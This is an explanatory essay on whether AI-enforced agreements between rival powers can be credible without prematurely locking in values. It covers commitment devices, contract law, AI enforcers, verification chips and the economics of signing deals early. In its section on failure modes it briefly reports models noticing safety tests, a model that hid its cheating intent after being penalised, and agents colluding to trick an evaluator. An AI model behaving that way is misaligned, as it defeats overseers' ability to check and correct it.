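# Binding commitments and moral progress: can AI-enforced agreements be credible without freezing early values?

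## What is a binding commitment, and what does it mean to lock in values?

A commitment is a promise, or a declared course of action, that someone has made hard to go back on. People commit themselves by signing contracts, paying deposits and staking their reputations. States sign treaties, and in earlier centuries they exchanged hostages. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that whoever made it will keep it even when breaking it would benefit them. Many agreements that would benefit everyone involved fail because the parties cannot make credible commitments, which is why lawyers and economists study them.

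Advanced AI might monitor and enforce agreements that no court can enforce today, including agreements between great powers. It might also keep an agreement in force for a very long time, along with the moral views its drafters held when they wrote it. Most writers on the subject have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

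### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival powers, North and East, agree not to race for military dominance. Each then decides whether to keep the agreement or break it. The numbers below show how much each side values the result, with North's number first.

| | East keeps | East breaks |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North breaks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If East keeps the agreement, North gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If East breaks it, North gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Whatever East does, North gains 1 by breaking the agreement, and East is in the same position. So both break it, and each gets 1 instead of 3. They lose the whole surplus, which is the 4 they would have gained together from a deal compared with having none. This happens even though both sides understand the situation. Talking doesn't help much, because a side that planned to cheat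 would make the same promises as one that didn't.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a game of this shape and noted that taking turns does not solve the players' problem. If North moves first and keeps the agreement, East can break it and collect 4. An enforceable promise from East to keep the agreement if North does would solve the problem. When both sides must move at once, both need to be able to make such promises. Schelling compared this power to a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which is useful because a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

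A commitment device works by changing the payoffs. Suppose North and East each deposit 2 units with an outsider, who returns a deposit only if the depositor keeps the agreement. If the other side keeps the agreement, breaking it now yields 4 − 2 = 2, while keeping it yields 3. If the other side breaks it, breaking yields 1 − 2 = −1, while keeping yields 0. Keeping the agreement is the better choice in both cases. Any forfeit above 1 would do, because a side gains 1 by breaking the agreement. If the device works, both sides get their deposits back.

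Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so his claim that he cannot go above $16,000, which was false before the bet, is now true. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

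Schelling also pointed out that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The seller can threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Once everyone with a stake joins the negotiation, the bet no longer constrains anybody. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation becomes too expensive, or dealing with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

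### Who can check it, who can break it, who can undo it

Teaching texts often reduce all this to a formula. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, requires commitments to be "observable and irreversible". But the formula doesn't specify who must be unable to reverse them. This matters in the house bet, which the buyer could not cancel alone but the buyer, seller and third party could cancel together. It helps to distinguish three properties.

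One is whether others can verify the commitment. They may need to check that the device exists and works as its owner claims, and they may also need to check whether the owner is keeping the promise. Both can fail. A voter who sells a vote in a secret ballot cannot prove delivery, so, as Schelling remarked, the briber may have to pay on the election result instead. Some facts are plain to the parties but impossible to prove to a judge, a gap that O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, counts among the reasons why contracts leave so much unsaid. For AI the harder part may be checking the device. A state could hand its retaliation policy to an AI system built to punish any breach, its own included, and its rival might still have no way to confirm that the system would do so, a difficulty raised in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).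 (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

A separate question is how hard it is for one party to break the commitment alone, which is what people usually mean by how "binding" it is. A penalty discourages breaking it, while a device that removes the choice makes breaking it impossible. Even a very firm commitment can't induce others to act if they don't know about it. A public pledge with nothing to enforce it is known to others but easy to break. An agreement may also grant a right of unilateral exit, which lets one party leave or reopen the deal without the others' consent.

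Whether all the parties together can undo a commitment is the property that gets the least attention. Ending or changing an agreement with everyone's consent is called mutual release. Most promises allow it, since the person who receives a promise can usually excuse the person who made it, but some arrangements don't. Schelling imagined two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and can find no promise that either would trust, so they make the island useless. Each can see that the other has complied, and neither can cheat, but they also can't reverse the decision later, even if both want to.

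### What contract law refuses to enforce

Ordinary contracts lack this last kind of firmness. A party that walks away alone may have to pay damages, but two parties who both want out can agree to end the contract, even if they once promised each other never to do so.

The classic statement of the rule comes from the 1919 New York case *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* The company had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and said that the parties could waive or alter its terms only in writing. Beatty bought into some neighbouring claims with a partner. The company's president and general manager knew of this and consented, but not in writing. Years later, after buying the claims itself, the company argued that the unwritten consent had no effect and that Beatty's profit belonged to the company.

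Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, disagreed. "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," he wrote, and "no limitation self-imposed can destroy their power to contract again." Beatty got his share, $27,300 and 5,460 shares in the Yukon Gold Company. The case is a little weaker as authority than those sentences suggest, because two judges dissented and Cardozo gave a second ground for the same result, that the company had merely chosen among the remedies open to it. The clause also restricted only the form of a change. Judges were still citing *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* in 2018, when the UK Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Rock Advertising v MWB* and upheld a clause that required changes to be in writing. But even when changes must be in writing, the parties can change whatever they like if both sign.

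Some scholars think the law gives people too little power here. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, observed that lawyers had traditionally seen a contract as a way for each party to bind itself, and argued that it could also be a way for both to bind themselves jointly, against a change that both will later want. She proposed that the law should let at least sophisticated parties write contracts that nobody can modify, which existing law did not allow. It may seem odd to want protection from one's own future agreement. The reason is that some terms do their work beforehand. A penalty that would hurt both sides deters a breach only if both expect it to apply, and after a breach both may prefer to drop it. If everyone foresees that they will drop it, it deters less. (Economists have worked out when this matters and when it doesn't, with mixed results.)

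Smart contracts may provide a binding commitment that courts will not. They are scripts that automatically carry out an agreement on a shared ledger that no one can alter. In *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani concluded that such scripts could make contracts impossible to renegotiate. In the more careful 2019 version of the paper, they expected courts to put up hurdles but thought judges might let sophisticated parties bind themselves this way.

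AI could extend this idea well beyond payments on a ledger. Rivals who distrust each other might jointly build AI systems that embody a compromise between them and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. The systems would not need a court's permission to keep enforcing the compromise if the parties later changed their minds. But the builders could also design them to accept any amendment that all the parties request. The parties would therefore choose, when designing the enforcer, whether they can undo their own agreement, which the law has so far mostly decided for them.

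### Lock-in, and when it comes too early

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes a jointly built enforcer and gives a careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign if they knew far more than anyone alive, as if they had watched millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction is one example of lock-in, and global value lock-in is another. In global value lock-in, powerful actors might at first come to hold many different values, but later they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This need not last forever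 to count, but it should last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used a simpler definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He also describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. His definition leaves open for whom change must be almost impossible. If a ruler could abolish an unjust law at any time but never will, the law does not look locked in on Ord's wording, since the ruler has the power to change it. On the probabilistic definition it is locked in, because nobody well informed would expect it to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) prefers the probabilistic definition for this reason, and treats rulers who could change course but won't as a central case.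 The difference matters a lot for agreements, because a treaty that its parties are free to amend may still lock something in if they are very unlikely to all agree to amend it.

A locked-in world can still change. *What is lock-in*, a survey by the group Formation Research, defines the term as stability over a long time, so the Great Wall of China is an example. The probabilistic definition is instead about the range of possible futures. If one country came to dominate the world, that could rule out most of what might otherwise have happened, even if the country's government changed many times afterwards.

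The definition is neutral about whether lock-in is bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede as a drawback that it covers both a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should look and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The word "premature" distinguishes the first case from the second. Value lock-in is premature when it happens before the people concerned have had a fair chance to examine and correct their values. What counts as a fair chance is a matter of judgement, but the rash decision clearly doesn't allow one.

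### Moral progress without moral truth

People who worry about premature lock-in suppose that later values might be better than present ones, so they need a standard for "better". Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so for them progress means getting closer to those truths. Without assuming realism, we can still define moral progress as a change in values that people would endorse after reflection because they can say what was wrong with their earlier thinking. Reflection here means examining one's values with better information, better arguments and more time, and being ready to change them. People might realize, for example, that they had defended slavery with false beliefs about the people they enslaved, or had claimed a liberty for themselves that they had no reason to deny to others.

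Forethought's 2026 essay applies a similar test to deals. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost money on fire insurance, but buying it was not a mistake. Someone who grows wiser and sees that the reasoning was bad when they signed has found a real error, however things turned out. This kind of error doesn't require a moral fact independent of what people think.

Endorsement after the event is not enough by itself. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a religious zealot who uses future technology to make his own faith unshakeable. He will always approve of his values, but only because he has destroyed his ability to question them. So the process of change also matters, and it is reasonable to require that people could accept it as fair beforehand. *Persistent Path-Dependence* also suggests that moral progress may happen mainly because new generations replace old ones, a view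 of scientific progress often credited to Max Planck. If so, later generations also need a chance to reflect, even though many of their members will never sign an agreement.

This definition of progress covers what it means to correct a mistake, but without moral realism it does not guarantee that two parties who both reflect well will agree. Each might improve by its own standards while moving further from the other.

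### The tension

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. There is reason to doubt that rivals could build an agreement like that and still trust it if they made it before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI.

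1. Some agreements about the world after AGI would leave every rival better off, but only if each can rely on the others to keep them.
2. Rivals can rely on such an agreement only if no party can break or reopen it alone, and perhaps only if the parties cannot easily undo it together.
3. Some of these agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, so the parties must make them early, before they have had much time to reflect.
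4. The values that people hold at that point probably contain serious mistakes, which later reflection would reveal.
5. An agreement firm enough to satisfy premise 2 will protect those mistakes along with everything else in it.
6. Therefore rivals must either give up the gains from these agreements or risk locking in values prematurely.

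## How could AI make an agreement that nobody can break?

No court can force great powers to keep their agreements, so those agreements have depended on the soldiers, officials and inspectors who carry them out, but these people can change sides or lose interest. Most proposals for binding commitments after AGI replace them with AI systems whose goals and code both parties can check. The proposals differ mainly in where the enforcing system runs: inside each party's own forces, in a separate force the parties build together, in the programs that act for them, or in the chips that run all their AI.

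### A treaty enforced by AGI

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* starts with the simplest case, in which a single dominant power or coalition wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. Doing so would take four steps.

1. Align an AGI, so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police robot might follow the constitution by design, stop anyone from building forces that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
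3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the systems now in charge, which have learned and changed in the meantime, still have the goal they started with.

The reloading step would let judges ask what the drafters meant by consulting a system that the drafters trained themselves, exactly as they left it. Ordinary constitutional law has no equivalent, and judges argue about what long-dead drafters meant.

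A treaty between two countries also requires each to be able to verify that all the military and law-enforcement AI in the other follows the treaty. *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers this possible at least in principle, if interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) advances far enough. Even this demanding standard may not be enough, because states also act through agents such as state-owned companies. If the treaty doesn't bind the AI system running such a company, that system could build up forbidden capacity because doing so serves its owner, without anyone in the government having ordered a breach.

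### Devices that punish their own side

Each party could instead limit its own future choices. In the previous section's game between North and East, for example, North could threaten to answer any breach with a strike that would lower North's payoff by 1 and East's by 3. If East believed the threat, it would keep the agreement, because breaking it would yield 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 3. But once East has broken the agreement, North's payoff is 0, and striking would reduce it to −1. East may well guess that North's leaders would not strike.

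An AI system that controlled the strike and that no leader could call off would remove this doubt. The Soviet Union built a crude forerunner, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. Forethought's essay on post-AGI agreements suggests that AI could retaliate automatically but much more selectively, and meet a small breach with a small penalty. It also suggests that each side could write the terms of the deal into systems that would damage that side itself if it defected, badly enough that defecting would no longer be worthwhile. This works like the deposits described earlier, but without an outsider to hold the money.

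The difficulty is checking the other side's device. East would have to know that North's device has no hidden off switch and that it would be triggered by the same acts East would consider breaches. This may be even harder than observing North's conduct, because the device does nothing as long as everyone complies, so years of peace provide little evidence that it works.

### An enforcer that both sides build

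Game theorists study a simple relative of the joint enforcer, a mediator to whom players can hand over their decision. The mediator publishes its rule in advance. Suppose the rule is to keep the agreement on behalf of both sides if both have delegated, and to break it on behalf of a side that has delegated alone. North and East then face this game:

| | East delegates | East keeps | East breaks |
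|---|---|---|---|
| North delegates | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| North keeps | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North breaks | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for North than any other choice, and it is strictly better if East delegates too. Both can therefore delegate and get 3 each, without either risking being the only one to keep the agreement.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six language models in four games of this general type. With no mechanism in place, every model defected throughout. The experimenters then added repeated play, reputations, mediators, or contracts under which players pay each other depending on their actions. Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation, while cooperation based on repeated play fell drastically when the models kept changing partners.

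Promises alone seem to have little effect on such models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of nine frontier models a publicly announced action, then let it choose privately what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The experimenters had assigned the promises, so models might be more likely to keep promises of their own, and some of the breaches harmed nobody. Still, the contrast with *CoopEval* suggests that models cooperated there because their agreements were enforced. The software in that experiment automatically carried out every mediated decision and every payment, but states have no such software.

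Countries would need a mediator with an army to make an agreement that none of them could break. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to the deal's terms and strong enough to deter either country. A human enforcer strong enough to be credible would also be a very valuable target for capture. An AI enforcer might resist capture better, since its designers could in principle make its motives tamper-proof and easy to verify.

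One advantage of building one device together, rather than two separately, is that each side can watch the training from the beginning and keep a copy of the result for comparison. But the same access lets each side's engineers plant a weakness that only they know about. A slower approach is to make the parties depend on each other by merging functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, competition rules and, for some, the currency.

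### Programs that read each other's code

The arrangements described so far all need a device that can inflict a penalty. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that agreements can hold without one if each party acts through a program and the programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea clearly and extends it.

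Suppose North and East each submit a program that keeps the agreement if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. Both programs keep the agreement, and each side gets 3. If North submits a different program instead, East's program breaks the agreement, and North gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

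This program is fragile, since one extra space in either party's code would make both defect even if they wanted to cooperate. A sturdier design, called DupocBot for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

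DupocBot can cooperate with its own copy, though this is less obvious because each copy seems to be waiting for the other. Let C be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of C exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so C will be true. The proof system can prove this conditional itself. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows that any system able to prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result here once the permitted search is long enough, so the copies find the proof and cooperate.

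Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria among eight programs and found some with full cooperation, some with none, and one with partial cooperation. They also simulated populations in which programs that score well become more common. When every program was fully readable, every simulated population of those eight ended in full cooperation.

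The results for partial transparency matter more for treaties, since no state will ever see everything another state runs. In these experiments, a program receives only a signal about its opponent and cooperates if the opponent is sufficiently likely to be one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent produced no cooperation, and one that removed 48% produced full cooperation. When they required only 50%, removing 7% or 14% was enough, depending on the type of signal. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on a convention about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but the transition is less clean. A government that stakes its survival on a treaty will presumably want something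 close to certainty, so it would need to see nearly everything the other state runs.

Powerful AI systems are also not short programs that people can prove theorems about. One way around this is to have language models judge the code instead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated version of the game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed telltale names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Today's models would probably do better. But code written to fool the reader is a harder test, and when the researchers had models write their own programs, those told to deceive produced feints, meaning code that seemed intended mainly to mislead the opponent.

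In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players wrote their strategies in plain English instead of code. A language model applied each strategy to every other one to decide whether its author would share a sum of money or take it all. The winning strategy, out of nine, was to share with exactly those who would share with it, and pure selfishness came last. Glass contrasts this with an earlier tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing that code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

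All these experiments assume that the program or text a player shows is the one that runs. Outside a laboratory, ensuring this is the difficult part. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that committing through code is problematic when others cannot fully inspect the code or when its owner can change it after inspection.

### Chips that check the rules

A party can change software in seconds and in secret, while advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used, and putting both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Such chips could confirm that a model has passed certain tests, or that its training used no more than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the model itself. The firmware could also stop the chip from doing anything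 that a set of rules forbids. The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that an ordinary inspectorate might not be enough, because there may be no organisation that all parties would trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes. The design is therefore open source, so that everyone can study it. Early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

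The word "flexible" refers to updates. AI changes quickly, and the designers want the checks to change with it, so someone must have the power to install new ones. Who holds that power determines what kind of commitment the chips provide. If one government or chipmaker can issue updates alone, it can release itself whenever it likes, and the others have only its promise. If every party must sign an update, no party can release itself alone, but all of them can agree to release each other. If a majority is enough, some parties can rewrite the deal against the will of the rest. If nobody can update the chips, the parties have to live with any mistakes in the first version, including security holes that an attacker may find later. The parties could allow security patches freely and require unanimity only for changes to the rules, but someone would have to check that a patch doesn't conceal a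 rule change, which brings back the need for mutual inspection.

### Why it could last for millions of years

Past regimes decayed because leaders died, successors disagreed with them, and officials or soldiers rebelled. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid all three problems.

The argument begins with storage. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies and a majority rule, the stored value goes wrong only if at least two copies flip, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. If errors are independent, the chance falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and known error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less duplication. Computation can be protected in a similar way with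 a modest increase in steps, from *w* to roughly *w* log *w*. A meteor or an earthquake could still destroy all the copies in one place, so the institution would spread them around the world and replace any that it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase all of them.

Even if a goal is stored perfectly, the AI systems acting on it may drift away from it, because they must learn in order to be useful and what they learn might gradually change their aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, describe the situation differently to each, and have them compare conclusions. It could reset systems that do routine work to a well-tested state as often as it liked. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors that have had less exposure to whatever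 might corrupt them. If drift is random, a majority vote among many slightly different systems would remove most of it. If some argument kept changing the systems' aims, the institution could keep them away from it or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophical and technological progress, which would protect the goal even if it were foolish.

They regard the arguments about storing information and resisting outside disruption as solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no convincing objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support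 a probability of at least 20%. These judgements, from 2023, are about what would be feasible with AGI, not whether anyone will do it.

The figures also assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. A jointly built enforcer stronger than both its makers might have that dominance, but two countries that sign a treaty and keep their own armies would not. The figures therefore don't apply to most of the arrangements described above.

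### How it could fail

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of this alignment problem. The systems need not be smarter than people or compete with less careful designs, which a dominant institution could ban, and a goal close to the intended one would often be good enough. This seems reasonable for a secure institution with decades to spare, but rivals who must strike their deal early in an intelligence explosion have neither security nor time. *AGI and Lock-in* explicitly does not argue that very stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. A partial answer is that such an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and become more stable as its methods improve. But rivals would then have to trust the enforcer during the most dangerous years,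 when it would be at its weakest.

Inspection could also miss a system that behaves well in every test and badly only when it meets an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factored yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose extra supervision whenever the system meets an unprecedented input, along with tools for reading its internal computations. They also expect that testers at least as capable as the system could design tests that it cannot distinguish from real situations.

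That may be difficult, because models already notice tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested. These remarks don't show that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it, since a model that suspected a test everywhere might behave well everywhere. But if a model suspects tests less often in real use, its test results would overstate how well it behaves there.

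Reading a model's written reasoning helps only while the model states its intentions openly. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for openly planning to cheat on its tasks in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. A party to a treaty could deliberately train its systems this way before the arrival of inspectors, who would have less help than a company's own researchers do.

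The remedies for drift also have weaknesses. Majority votes correct independent errors, but copies of one model share any flaws from its training, so they may all make the same mistake. AI supervisors might also side with the systems they supervise. Duclaux and colleagues mention incidents at OpenAI in 2026 in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Their main concern is this kind of collusion, and their findings about transparency apply to it. If AI systems that know more about each other cooperate more easily, the openness that lets two countries' systems keep a treaty could also help an enforcer's components conspire against both countries.

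Even a faithful enforcer can punish only the breaches it detects. Suppose it detects a breach with probability *q* and the offender then loses a forfeit *F*. In the game between North and East, where breaking the agreement gains 1, keeping it is the better choice as long as *q* × *F* is greater than 1. With a forfeit of 2, the enforcer only has to detect more than half of breaches. This supports Forethought's remark that parties may accept a deal with some chance of falling apart. But the calculation assumes that the enforcer can still collect the forfeit after the breach. It may be unable to if a party secretly gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and Forethought worries that the key technologies could be easy to amass in secret. Rules built into chips don't constrain chips made without them in a hidden factory. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes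 that the enforcer could, if necessary, assign a loyal AI to watch each person, at a cost of a small fraction of the world's output. However, the parties would have to accept that surveillance before they had long experience with the system carrying it out.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

No existing AI agreement has anything like these mechanisms. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. Such talks may well help prevent a crisis, but they don't limit what either country may build.

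Leading AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went a little further at a summit in Seoul the same month. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. If both governments keep to this understanding, neither can build a modern Dead Hand, because a system that retaliates automatically with nuclear weapons is credible only if no human can overrule it. The understanding doesn't cover devices that rely on other weapons or on economic penalties.

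## Why would rivals want to bind themselves early?

Forethought's 2026 essay on post-AGI agreements argues that some valuable deals become impossible if rivals wait to make them. Many people who worry about lock-in conclude that rivals should put off any lasting agreement until they know more about the world after AGI and have had time to examine their values. Insurance is the simplest example of a deal that can't wait. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but nobody will insure a house against a strike that has already happened. Similarly, two powers that don't know which will come out ahead can insure each other against losing, but only before they find out.

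Economists call the general result the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who formalised an idea of Jacques Drèze's. People cannot share a risk once everyone knows how it turned out, so news that arrives before they have insured can leave them worse off. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, describes a survey in which 57 per cent of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer turned down a free genetic test. One of the reasons listed against testing was the possible loss of health insurance.

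### Two powers and one prize

Suppose North and East each control 10 units of resources, and one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will then control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value *r* units at log₁₀ *r*, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Forethought uses this example with the United States and China as the rivals.

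Winning is worth log₁₀ 10,000 = 4 and losing is worth log₁₀ 1 = 0, so at even odds the race is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to each side. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so 100 is the race's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a side would consider just as good as racing. Giving each side 100 units would make both indifferent between a deal and the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. An even split of the full 10,000 would give each side 5,000.

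If North wins with probability *p*, its certainty equivalent is 10⁴ᵖ and East's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is whatever remains of the total:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| North's chance of winning | Least North would accept | Least East would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Until the race is decided, both sides would do better under some deal than by racing, but the terms that achieve this become more and more lopsided. Both prefer an even split to racing as long as neither has more than about a 92.5 per cent chance of winning.

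### Why the surplus shrinks

News will change *p* as the race goes on, but North and East cannot expect it to move in any particular direction. If both expected North's chance to rise from 90 per cent to 95 by next year, they would already put it at 95. Today's estimate is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

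The surplus is a concave function of *p*, meaning that its graph is shaped like an arch. (Its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾), is always negative.) On such a curve, an equal chance of a step to the left or to the right lowers the height on average. Suppose North's chance is 90 per cent and next year's news is equally likely to make it 85 or 95. The surplus will either rise by about 1,470 or fall by about 2,330, so on average it falls by about 430. Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about concave functions, extends this to any starting point and any kind of news:

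E[S(pₜ₊₁) | pₜ] ≤ S(pₜ)

In this model the leader has a reason to wait, though one might expect the weaker side to hold out in the hope that its luck will change. In the same example, suppose the two sides would divide the surplus equally whenever they signed. Signing now would give North 6,989 units and East 3,011. Waiting a year is worth as much as 7,141 guaranteed units to North but only 2,630 to East. East can therefore offer North 7,200 to sign now and keep 2,800, which is better for both than waiting.

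When the odds change, there are still 10,000 units to divide, and the surplus shrinks mainly because the leader could now expect more from racing. Suppose that North and East wait at even odds for news that will make one of them a 90 per cent favourite, then sign and divide the surplus equally. Before the news, each side would value that prospect the same as 4,587 guaranteed units, compared with the 5,000 it would get by signing immediately. Waiting therefore lowers the value of the deal to each side by about 8 per cent if they are sure to sign later. If instead one of them wins before they sign, waiting leaves them with the original gamble, which is worth 100 units to each side. Most of the reason to sign early is therefore the risk of never signing at all.

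### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model gives both sides the same estimate of the odds. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that there is only one true probability that a given side would win, so rational rivals should know that some settlement is better for both than fighting. But if both are too optimistic, they may fail to find it. In the model, optimism does surprisingly little harm. If North and East each think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 is enough to satisfy both. If each thinks it has a 95 per cent chance, their demands add up to more than 12,600 and they race.

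The odds for the United States and China are in dispute. In September 2026, *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. A gap between models also doesn't show how likely either country is to dominate the other, and both governments have reasons to hide what they know.

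This particular surplus depends on aversion to risk. If both sides cared equally about every unit, an even chance of 10,000 would be about as good as a guaranteed 5,000, and the surplus would vanish. With a milder aversion, under which *r* units are worth √*r*, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900, half as large as before. Fearon thinks it plausible that leaders dislike gambling when they could lose a war, with Hitler as a possible exception. But some values favour the gamble. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so a coin toss for everything is twice as good as an even split.

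When a contest would use up resources, rivals can both gain by making a deal instead, even if they don't mind risk. In Fearon's example, two states can either divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of getting it all. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. A hurried race to build AGI might also harm the winner, most obviously if it ended in an accident.

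The model has only two contenders, and one of them must win. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a treaty between the two governments would have to bind many companies too. A decisive advantage is not inevitable either. If there is an even chance that nobody wins and each side ends up with 5,000 units anyway, the certainty equivalent rises from 100 to 707 and the surplus falls to about 8,590, which is still large. More contenders would increase the surplus, because each would have a smaller chance of winning and so would accept less, as little as 10 units each with four equal rivals. But all four would have to sign, and any could hold out for better terms.

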